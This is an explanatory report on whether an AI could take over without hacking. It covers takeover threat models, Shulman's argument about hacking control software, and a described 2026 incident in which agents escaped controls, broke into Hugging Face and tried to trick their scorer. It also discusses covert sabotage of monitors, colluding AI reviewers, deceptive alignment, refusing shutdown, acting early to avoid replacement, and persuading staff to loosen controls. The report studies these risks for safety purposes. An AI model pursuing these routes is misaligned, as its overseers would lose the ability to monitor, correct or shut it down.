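# Could AI take over without hacking?

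## What does hacking do in accounts of AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control over what happens, and people can no longer stop them. Many published accounts of how this could happen include hacking near the beginning. The AI exploits a flaw in the servers it runs on, copies itself to someone else's machines, or empties bank accounts to fund the rest of its plan. Hacking here means gaining or using access to computer systems by technical means, without authorisation.

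If an AI needed to hack computers to take over, governments and companies could prevent a takeover by making computers very hard to break into. But if it could instead take over by persuading people, earning money or holding authority that people gave it, strong computer security would block only one of the possible routes.

### Takeover, disempowerment and misalignment

Writers on AI takeover differ on how severe an outcome must be to count as one. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, uses "defeat" for an outcome in which people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and he leaves out subtler harms such as manipulation. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) puts more weight on humanity's loss of control over its future, which could happen with everybody still alive. The definition above takes the wider view, in which a takeover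 depends on who decides and whether people could still stop it.

Disempowerment is a broader term still, meaning that people lose effective influence over their future. This happens in any takeover, but it can also happen without one, even if no AI planned it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity the fifth of six steps in an argument for catastrophe by 2070. He put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also explains that a capable, power-seeking AI would work against people trying to regain control of it, unlike an industrial disaster such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

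A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers and users intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes several competing senses in which researchers use "alignment". In the sense that matters for takeover, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world".

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical company that trains an AI to write changes to software. Human programmers compare the proposed changes, reward the better ones, and click a "merge" button to accept those that are good enough. The company wants a system that writes useful code, but it gets one whose goal is to have people click "merge". For a long time nobody can see the difference, because writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. The two goals lead to different behavior once the system finds another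 way to get clicks. The AI doesn't have to be conscious for this to happen, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is a common misconception that a misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known inventory of what an AI would need for a takeover comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. It names six "cognitive superpowers", and Katja Grace's chapter summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 8*, gives the purpose of each:

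- Intelligence amplification lets an AI make itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing lets it reach distant goals against opposition.
- Social manipulation wins it support, steers what people do, and can get it out from under human control.
- Hacking brings it stolen hardware, money and infrastructure, and is another way out of human control.
- Technology research gives it military force, surveillance or space transport.
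- Economic productivity earns it money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower would therefore outclass all the world's security engineers together. A much weaker hacker could still get into a badly defended server, so an AI could make some use of hacking long before it met Bostrom's standard.

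Other abilities on Bostrom's list serve several of the same purposes as hacking. Social manipulation can free an AI from human control, and economic productivity can bring in money. No other ability on the list directly provides the hardware and infrastructure that an AI could steal by hacking, although money buys a good deal of both. Hacking therefore looks like one of several means to these ends, and Carlsmith's report suggests the same. His examples of tasks that confer power in today's world are scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. He does not name hacking, though the examples are only illustrative and "engineering" could cover it.

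Bostrom adds that an AI need not start with all six. For a system that can raise its own intelligence, he writes, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach". In Grace's example, an AI with strong AI research skills uses them to build the social skills it lacks. By the same reasoning, an AI that starts out poor at hacking may get better at it. An AI that cannot improve itself would need people to improve it. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an extraordinarily manipulative AI could get human AI researchers to do this, and that one with a lot of money and ordinary social skills probably could too. The money could come from hacking or from business.

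One objection to this argument comes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that made humans dominant. In a book review that Grace quotes, Davis replies that the much larger increase in earlier animals had no such effect, and he asks whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, an AI could have one superpower and still fail to use it to gain the others.

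The other objection is about how capable an AI must be to pose a threat. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, thinks it is a mistake to consider only AIs that are superhuman at everything. An AI with just the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover would be dangerous enough, and his examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How much of a capability an AI needs depends on the defences it faces. Sotala makes this point about biological weapons, but it also applies to hacking, because breaking in takes more skill when computer security is better.

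### Five uses of hacking

Hacking serves different purposes in different accounts of AI takeover, so whether a takeover needs hacking is too coarse a question. This report sorts the purposes described in published accounts into five categories. Bostrom's entry on hacking covers all of them except obtaining information.

1. Escaping software controls, meaning the programs that train, monitor, restrict and can switch off an AI system. Karnofsky imagines AIs that find security holes in their company's servers and use them to set up "fakery". To the company's staff the AIs appear to be hard at work on profitable projects, while in fact they use the server farm as a headquarters of their own.
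2. Obtaining computing power. In a story from *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a user leaves a model searching for facts for several weeks, until acquiring information becomes its overriding drive. More computers would let it search faster, so it tries to hack into machines with GPUs, the processors on which AI models run, and start more copies of itself there.
3. Obtaining money. The software-writing AI that Shah and colleagues describe runs illicit copies of itself on other people's computers, and the copies break into financial systems and steal billions of dollars.
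4. Obtaining information. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions an AI that steals sensitive information to gain bargaining leverage.
5. Seizing or disabling equipment. Here a real case exists, though people were behind it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites Stuxnet, a computer worm built to attack industrial control systems, which reportedly damaged 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Karnofsky extends the idea to AIs that infiltrate computers worldwide until they can disable or control most other people's equipment.

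To test a proposed route to takeover without hacking, we can check whether the AI could get each of the five things on the list another way or do without it. An AI with money and a cooperative human could rent servers for computing power, for example. It might not need to seize equipment at all. Karnofsky notes that if people already use AIs to operate large numbers of military drones, the AIs have little left to seize.

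A route also has to pass on all five counts together. An AI that has earned a fortune has not taken over if its developer can still switch it off. But some uses matter only because they lead to others. In Shah and colleagues' story, the AI uses the stolen billions to bribe people to click "merge" on whatever it submits. An AI that could win those people over without bribes would not need the theft, and might not need the extra copies that carried it out.

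### Hacking, social engineering and authorised access

The test gives clear results only if hacking is clearly defined. The narrower definition covers only computer systems, but some writers use the word very broadly. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argues in *The Coming AI Hackers* that the tax code is also a kind of code, a set of rules for calculating the tax owed from a year's financial information. On that view, someone who exploits a tax loophole is hacking. The comparison is useful, but it would make nearly every clever use of rules count as hacking, and the question of whether an AI could take over without hacking would lose most of its meaning.

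Access that an owner grants is not hacking, even if the owner comes to regret it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for both granted access and hacking when it says that people would have to deploy dangerous systems where they "have or can gain" the access to cause harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes granted access, warning that companies may hand parts of their AI research to a misaligned agent and give it the permissions of an employee. Such an agent could do great damage without hacking, much as a disloyal employee could. Exploiting a software flaw to reach a system that its permissions did not cover would be hacking.

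An AI might gain access by hiding its goals from an owner who would have refused had they known them. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when a system conceals its goals until it can pursue them without interference. The owner was deceived but still chose to grant access, and the system bypassed no safeguard to get it, so security software that looks for intruders would find nothing. Such cases are best classed as authorised access.

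Social engineering means deceiving a person into granting access or taking an action, often as one step of a cyberattack. For example, an AI might phone an employee, pose as the IT department and ask for a password. A flawless operating system would not prevent this, because the call works by persuasion. But the purpose of the call is to break into a computer system, and anything the AI does with the password is unauthorised use. A takeover route that depends on such calls therefore still involves hacking, although it needs less technical skill than one that depends on software flaws.

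Renting servers under a false identity is more of a borderline case. Karnofsky points out that nobody has to appear in person to rent server time, so an AI might impersonate a customer. That would be fraud, but it is hard to call it hacking in the narrow sense, because the provider sells the AI the same service it sells everyone else, and the AI accesses only what it has rented.

### Necessary, or only the easiest way

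Stories about AI takeover rarely make clear whether hacking is necessary or just the easiest way to take over. A single workable route that avoids hacking would refute the claim that it is necessary. Hacking could still be the easiest way, and an AI with a choice would probably use it, even if several other routes would also work, only more slowly or at greater risk of discovery.

A story in which an AI hacks its way to power is weak evidence for the first claim. Shah and colleagues call their own story "quite implausible" and use it to illustrate how a misgeneralised goal could lead to disaster. The hacking is one detail in it. Sotala objects to relying on any single scenario because each includes many specific details that critics can rightly attack. He prefers to reason in the form "A or B or C could happen". On that reasoning, showing that A is very hard lowers the total risk by an amount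 that depends on how likely B and C are.

The role of hacking may also depend on circumstances. Karnofsky considers two worlds. In one, companies run hundreds of millions of AIs throughout the economy, and the AIs acquire much of their access through ordinary work. In the other, more cautious world, people deliberately keep human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, and Karnofsky worries about any AI that can find enough security holes to get free and start copying itself. Hacking matters far more in this second world. Experts disagree about which combination of capabilities a loss of control would require, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

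### Planned takeover and unplanned disempowerment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the measures meant to control it, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. Chin similarly distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, and identifies only the sudden kind with AI takeover. But speed is a less reliable sign of takeover than planning, because an AI could carry out a plan over many years, and a society could come to depend on AI quite fast.

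People could lose their influence without any hacking by an AI if nobody planned the loss, as in the slow form known as gradual disempowerment, because no AI in these cases is trying to seize anything. An AI that was trying to take over might still need to hack, since people would resist if they understood what it was doing.

The two can still occur in the same scenario. In the first world Karnofsky describes, companies and governments spread AIs through the economy for ordinary commercial reasons, without intending to give up control. Some of these AIs are misaligned but mostly behave well, because good behaviour leads people to build more of them and trust them with more. By the time the misaligned AIs act together, people have already given them much of what a hacker would have had to steal.

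## Must an AI first hack the software that controls it?

An AI takeover would end people's ability to correct the AI or switch it off. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed how this might happen in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The route he emphasized most was the AI hacking the software that controls it. His reasoning is the strongest argument that this hacking has to come before the rest of a takeover.

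Shulman reasons backwards from the late stages of a takeover, arguing that by the time AIs are using robots to shoot people, or controlling territory, they have been doing forbidden things for a while. Developers train an AI by rating its behaviour and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it does, so that highly rated behaviour becomes more common. If they had been rating those hostile acts, they would have rated them badly and the training would have changed the AI. So the training and supervision must have failed at some earlier point. Both rely on software, including the program that adjusts the weights, the tools for inspecting the AI's internal workings and the checks on what it does online. An AI that took over the computers running this software could rewrite it and then be openly hostile without anyone correcting it.

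To show that hacking is necessary, the argument needs five premises:

1. A takeover includes acts that people would punish if they saw them.
2. While the controls work, people see such acts.
3. People then train the AI out of them, or switch it off.
4. The controls are software.
5. An AI can defeat that software only by hacking it.

Shulman himself claims less than this. He applies his point to "many, many plans" that involve a lot of physical action, so it may not apply to other kinds of plans, and he never says that hacking is the only way to defeat the software.

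The argument does not require the AI to escape. When Patel asked what would happen once the AI was out, Shulman replied that it could take over the servers it was already running on. There are few giant server farms and people can easily find them, so an AI might do better to stay where it is and pretend nothing has changed. People would keep supplying it with chips and electricity while reading encouraging reports about its training.

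Shulman also explains why an AI would want to attack the controls first. As long as people control the servers, it has to perform well on everything they evaluate, including requests for plans to suppress a robot rebellion. Patel compared it to a communist spy in the Manhattan Project who did useful scientific work while passing on secrets. Shulman answered that nobody rewired the spy's brain whenever he helped or hindered the project, which is roughly what training does to an AI. He thinks this position is harder than any a human conspirator has faced. Computers are also an attractive target because, in his view, cybersecurity is much worse than physical security.

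### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI systems did escape human control by hacking. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

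The agents went after the software that judged them, which fits Shulman's account. But the incident is weak evidence that a takeover requires hacking. OpenAI had set these agents hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so their hacking is unsurprising. They were pursuing a test score, and might have used other methods if they had been pursuing power. Wijk and colleagues explain that even in this incident, posting on the agents' main message board took only the minimal permissions needed to install software. OpenAI eventually stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. According to the blog thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned on Patel's podcast in 2026 that humanity could find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a far more capable model.

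### Would people notice and correct hostile acts?

OpenAI's account gives reason to doubt that people would notice hostile acts in time. One of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI had software that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but was not running it on these tests. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

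A defender of Shulman could reply that the premise is about controls that work, and these were switched off. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the incident is an easy test for them. No outsider has confirmed the claim, because the independent investigation did not cover how well the safeguards work, as Greenblatt's summary (2026) explains. Even if the monitors work perfectly when they are on, an AI does not need to hack them when people have left them off.

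Noticing misbehaviour is only useful if training then makes it rarer. During one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible, OpenAI found rising rates of elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of its tools, and the training went on to reinforce this behaviour. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so if cheating earns one and nobody marks it down, the AI learns to cheat more. According to The Decoder, METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants independent investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes.

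Punishment can also teach an AI to be honest only when it would otherwise be caught. Shulman accepts that this could happen with an ideal AI that always knew when it would be caught, but he expects real systems to be worse at judging this, at least at first. Developers can build situations that tempt an AI to misbehave and see what it does. They can also set tests with an unmistakable result, such as asking it to break into an isolated computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. If the banana appears, they know the AI got through, even if they can't work out how.

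The claim that people would notice and correct an AI's hostile acts is plausible if they have thought to test for those acts, the monitors are on, and the scoring is sound. An AI company could meet those conditions, but one leading company did not in the summer of 2026.

### People who loosen the controls, and AIs that write them

Most controls on an AI are software, but people decide where to run them, how strict to make them and what to do when an alarm goes off. People may loosen these controls for ordinary reasons, as OpenAI did when it relaxed its safeguards to find out what its models could do. Shulman expects competition to loosen controls too. If several companies are within months of each other, each can argue that it must accept more risk or be overtaken by a rival that is no more careful. An AI that wanted weaker controls might only have to wait for people to loosen them, or argue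 that they should.

Shulman points out that people could still physically destroy the servers, at least until the AIs had infrastructure that could survive without human help or had gained control of human society. If people were ready to do that, hacking the software controls would not be enough for an AI to take over.

An AI also might not need to hack the software that controls it, because it may have written that software. Shulman himself mentions this case. Developers might use an AI to design the next generation of AI systems or the computing environment they run in, and it could build in weaknesses. When Patel doubted that people would let one AI control every robot, Shulman answered that AIs would have designed the robots' programming too, and would have made it vulnerable from the start. Patel then gave a human precedent from memory, saying that Ken Thompson, one of the creators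 of the Unix operating system, revealed when he received the Turing Award that he had given himself a secret login to Unix machines.

If an AI plants a weakness and later uses it to enter a system that its permissions do not cover, that is hacking. But an AI could also sabotage its work without entering any system it had no right to enter. For example, if a company asked it to write a monitoring program, it could deliberately write one that overlooks certain things. Defences against intruders would not stop this, but careful code review might, if the reviewers were competent and honest. Shulman's scenario assumes that AIs could not be relied on as reviewers, because all of them would like to take over and would cooperate to do it. If even a few were loyal to their developers, sabotage would be much riskier. Companies depend more on such reviews as they hand more programming and research to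 AI.

### Approved and punishable acts

Shulman's argument is about acts that people would punish, by correcting the AI or shutting it down, if they saw them. But people would knowingly allow many acts that could bring an AI power. Instead of stealing a million dollars, an AI could earn it by selling a useful service. Instead of threatening an official, it could give good advice, and the official would probably come back with more questions. It would not need to take over a stranger's servers if a company asked it to manage its own, as a company might well do. The permitted acts can bring much the same money, influence or computing power as the punishable ones, and the AI has no reason to hide them or to disable the software that records them.

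Training is better at preventing behaviour that people can easily check. Shulman notes that people can easily tell whether an AI has lied or stolen something, but find it much harder to tell whether its actions are leading society somewhere good, because the effects pass through many complicated steps. He presents this as grounds for some hope, since an AI might want a different future from the one people want and yet never act on that wish, because training has given it a strong aversion to lying and other forbidden acts. That aversion would rule out a violent takeover, but it would not stop the AI from pursuing the future it wanted by earning money honestly and giving sound advice.

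People may punish an AI for an act they would otherwise approve if they learn the motive behind it. A company that discovered its AI was giving excellent financial advice to become indispensable and eventually take control would presumably stop using it. Shulman hopes researchers will build "neural lie detectors", tools that examine an AI's internal workings for signs of deception. If these became reliable, good behaviour would no longer be enough to protect a misaligned AI. It would also have to defeat the lie detectors, which are themselves software, so Shulman's argument would apply to the approved route as well. Without such tools, people have to judge an AI mainly by what it does, so it could still take the approved route.

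The answer also depends on the definition of takeover. Shulman estimates a chance of between one in five and one in four that AIs overthrow the world's governments "by force or by hook or by crook". He excludes futures in which humanity freely decides to share power with AIs. Such an overthrow is hard to imagine without punishable acts. The wider definition used here is based on who makes the decisions, and it leaves open whether an AI could take over through approved acts alone.

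### Does the approved route still end in a hostile act?

Shulman replies persuasively that people who have approved every step so far can still change their minds. They may order the AI to hand back a role or to shut down, and an AI that means to keep its power must then refuse. Few acts are more punishable than refusing such an order. In one of Shulman's scenarios, rival governments distrust each other and authorise largely automated armies, which AIs help them build within months. The takeover consists of such an army disobeying an order from its government.

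In that scenario, the AIs had already hacked the computers and taken control of them when they refused. Otherwise, they would have had to hide their intention to refuse for years from tests and monitoring that still worked. Developers can test in advance how an AI responds to an order to stop, and they have good reason to do so.

But an AI could perhaps refuse successfully without hacking anything. Training corrects an act after it has happened, so it helps only if somebody can still retrain the AI. If people have put AIs in charge of the weapons and of the guards around the servers, a single refusal could be enough. The intention to refuse would have to survive all the testing, and people would have to lack any force of their own that could cut the power. The intention is more likely to survive if AIs wrote the tests or if people relaxed them. Whether people still have such a force depends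 on how much authority they have given away.

An AI might also never need to commit a hostile act or disobey a shutdown order. If hospitals, banks and armies all ran on it, people could keep the legal right to switch it off but not dare to, because doing so would cause too much harm.

Some AIs may not have time to wait for people to hand over that much. Shulman notes that an AI might act early because it expects its developers to replace it with a newer model, or because a longer wait gives people more chances to discover its plans. If the newer model had different goals, the older one would gain nothing from the trust people later placed in its successor. An AI that expected to be replaced within months would therefore have a much stronger reason to hack than one that expected to stay in use for years.

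## How persuasive are AI systems, and what limits them?

An AI that wanted looser controls could argue for them instead of hacking them. It could tell an engineer that a monitor raises too many false alarms, or tell a chief executive that a rival is about to overtake the company. How often this would work depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are. Since late 2024, researchers have tested this in several large experiments, mostly with paid participants who chat with an AI by text about political questions.

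Most of these experiments measure a persuasive effect, which is the change in people's stated agreement after a conversation, compared with a control group. An effect of 10 points means that people moved an average of 10 points further along a 100-point scale than the control group did, not that one person in ten changed sides.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The most direct comparison with skilled people comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments, in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations, and registered their methods in advance. A program matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that talked about something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants which they had. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for British policies,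 such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The AI beat every group of people it faced:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| World championship debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

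The researchers offered the experts cash bonuses of £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, reviewed their own results and saw what the AI would have said at key moments. The coaching narrowed the gap by only half a point. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and they received the topics a week ahead. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it nearly twice as far.

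The fourth experiment measured donations. The fundraising firm AppcoUK supplied 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, for which it had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group (about 7 pence), and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 points more (about 21 pence). In the June version of the paper, the gap was smaller, with the canvassers at 6.4 points and the AI at 17.2.

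All of this happened by text, which probably gave the AI an advantage over people who are used to raising money in person. Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle whether people would do better face to face, though they cite earlier studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive.

### Speed and volume

To find out why the AI won, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version to the debaters' message length and reply time, about 51 words and 92 seconds. Coached debaters were about as persuasive as this version. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and said they learned less from it, but they also found it more human.

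The researchers then compared AI and human persuaders after adjusting for how many claims each had made, and found no clear difference. This is consistent with the AI being more persuasive because it gives people more information in the same time. It does not prove that explanation, because the restriction made replies both shorter and slower, which could make a conversation less convincing for other reasons.

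*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, supports this. It tested AI models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the AI personal details about its listener, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and the researchers estimated that using ten times more computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. The final stages of training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart.

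*Just the Facts* (2026) compared versions of an AI in an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories. The version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did markedly worse than all the others. A version that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. Another version wrote roughly half as much as usual and very probably kept at least half of the effect. So the number of facts may matter less than having the right ones ready, at least when the listener believes something false and the AI can correct it.

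This explanation suggests that AI persuades much as a person would who had read everything and could type instantly, rather than through anything like mind control. An AI attempting a takeover could hold a great many conversations at once, so a modest advantage in each could add up to a large one across a country. But the advantage should shrink wherever people have time to prepare. In the experiments, participants could not paste in text they had written beforehand or type while waiting for a reply, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the ban on pasting may have slowed participants down. A security team that has a week to write a memo against a proposal can include as many facts as it likes.

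The advantage should also shrink when the listener already knows the facts. Most people have never looked closely at the case for raising the pension age, so an AI can give them a lot of new information. A security engineer knows the company's systems well and may notice when a claim about them is wrong or irrelevant. But engineers increasingly rely on AI to learn what is happening in those systems, and an AI that supplies the facts behind a decision may be able to influence it without having to win an argument.

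### Persuasion and accuracy

The more persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI to check 466,769 claims, and tested its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI set up for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

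The falsehoods do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. A better explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of good ones.

A misaligned AI could therefore achieve most of the available persuasive effect by telling the truth selectively, which would be harder to catch than lying. An AI that tried to be as persuasive as possible would make errors that people could find later. Those errors might not matter in a single chat with a stranger, who will probably never check, but they matter more with a colleague who will be there next month, or in an organisation that keeps records of what its AI systems tell people.

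### How long the effect lasts

Most of the persuasive effect wears off within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants in their comparison of AI and experts to answer the same questions again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded sharply. Participants in the donation study received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers could detect no effect of the earlier conversation on what they gave.

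The researchers did not register this follow-up in advance, and the people who responded to the invitation may differ from those who ignored it. But the drop is so large that one conversation probably doesn't change most people permanently.

How much this limits an AI depends on how long it needs people to stay persuaded. An engineer who approves a request for wider permissions has to be convinced only until the approval goes through. If nobody reviews the decision later, it stands even after the engineer's enthusiasm fades. Members of a political movement, however, have to stay loyal for years while opponents try to win them back.

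An AI could also talk to the same person many times. Participants in these experiments discussed each issue for a few minutes, but many people now use the same AI system every day at work. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the persuasive effect. They also warn that an AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against persuaders whom the audience knows and trusts. People might come to trust an AI in this way after it has helped them for months.

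### From opinions to actions

People who agree with an AI won't necessarily do what it asks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

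The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of the eight strategies the researchers compared, the one based on information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link.

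The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So an AI looking for help would do better to find people who partly agree with it than to convert its opponents. The explanation based on speed and volume fits the results on opinions well but may not apply to getting people to act. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six that nobody had told it to use.

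These actions required very little sacrifice. A signature takes a minute, and the donors gave away part of a pound the researchers had just handed them. Someone who copies an AI's weights for it, or switches off a monitor without permission, risks their career and possibly prison. The experiments don't show whether the effect shrinks gradually as the sacrifice grows or disappears once the act means betraying an employer. An AI could avoid the problem by asking only for things that seem harmless and within the person's job, but that would limit what it could ask for.

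### Wary listeners and rival AIs

People who guard a powerful AI may expect it to manipulate them. The participants in the comparison with experts had no such warning, and did not know whether they were talking to an AI. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers told one group beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, and the group's belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. That was slightly less than in the standard version, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite also found that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive.

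A warning of this kind is mild, though, because it gives people no reason to think that the AI is hostile or would gain from their agreement. The AI in that experiment was also arguing against conspiracy theories. An engineer who has just read that the model under test may be misaligned has much more reason to distrust it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey of eight experts for the research organisation FAR.AI. The experts expected a misaligned AI's persuasion to have sizeable effects on safety decisions but disagreed widely about how large they would be.

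In all of these experiments, the AI also faced no opposing persuader. In a real dispute, somebody would usually argue the other side, perhaps with an AI of their own. If the advantage comes from producing relevant facts quickly, an equally quick opponent should cancel much of it, though these experiments did not test that. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides can use the best systems, power could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

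A misaligned AI could be in a similar position if a company asked one copy of it to argue for loosening a control and another to argue against. The second copy could deliberately argue weakly, like the cooperating AI reviewers in Shulman's scenario, and the company would think it had heard both sides. A different developer's model would be a better check, provided it did not also want the control loosened.

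An AI also has to get people's attention to persuade them. The conversations about policy lasted about 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about politics. They also note that in online campaigns, the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Getting enough attention is a serious obstacle to swaying a whole electorate, but a much smaller one for an AI that works inside a company, where the staff consult it all day.

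### Would slightly superhuman persuasion be enough?

None of the AIs in these experiments came close to being able to talk anyone into anything, but an AI might not need that ability. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* came from an argument between its writer and a friend about whether being moderately more persuasive than people would be enough for a takeover.

The friend thinks it would not, because power already works something like an efficient market. Many capable people want it, so little is left for a newcomer to take. Societies also react in a way computers don't. An intruder can take control of a computer within a minute, but people notice when something strange is happening, adapt, and push back.

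The writer answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took over countries with human abilities, and that an AI could help one or more ambitious people do the same. These rulers would still have to work within limits, but the writer thinks they would have enough power for the AI's purposes. Twentieth-century dictators could order the construction of whatever their armies needed, and an AI could use that power to build what it needed to manage without people. If success depends on luck, the AI can back many candidates and put more effort into those who make progress. It can also wait for a crisis, and the writer expects AI to cause some, for instance through unemployment.

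These examples show that people can sometimes take over a country largely by winning supporters. They are much weaker evidence of how often this works, since people tend to remember the few who succeeded, and the writer concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many candidates improves the odds that one of them wins, but each failure is another chance for somebody to discover the AI's involvement. Success can also take longer than an AI facing early replacement could wait. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him an opportunity. A candidate who wins might then turn on the AI, although the writer thinks modern surveillance would make a dictator's subordinates easier to control.

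A shorter route is to persuade the head of an AI company. The writer thinks such people would be easier to persuade than most, because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built. With a company's leader on its side, an AI could reach everyone who talks to the company's chatbot. It could also put spyware into the code that the company's models write for customers. Planting spyware is hacking, so in this version of the argument the AI uses persuasion to get into a better position to hack. An AI that relied only on the chief executive's lawful authority would avoid hacking, but it would have to get its plans past the board, the staff and the government.

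The friend's point about adaptation is weaker here, because societies push back against what they notice, and a chief executive who takes advice from the company's own AI looks normal. If the advice is usually good and its facts are usually true, colleagues may have nothing to react to until a decision goes badly wrong. The point applies more strongly to a plan that needs mass support, because campaigns are public and rivals can copy whatever works.

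One reader of the essay argued that evolution has long been improving people's ability to persuade, but not their ability to do mathematics, so AI should overtake people later at persuasion than at mathematics. The experiments count against this for short text conversations, where AI is already ahead. They provide little evidence about the methods of cult leaders, who work through dependence and group pressure over months or years. Another reader imagined an AI that is merely likeable and mainly helps by bringing together a handful of skilled people who would not otherwise trust one another, which would not require it to outdo a champion debater.

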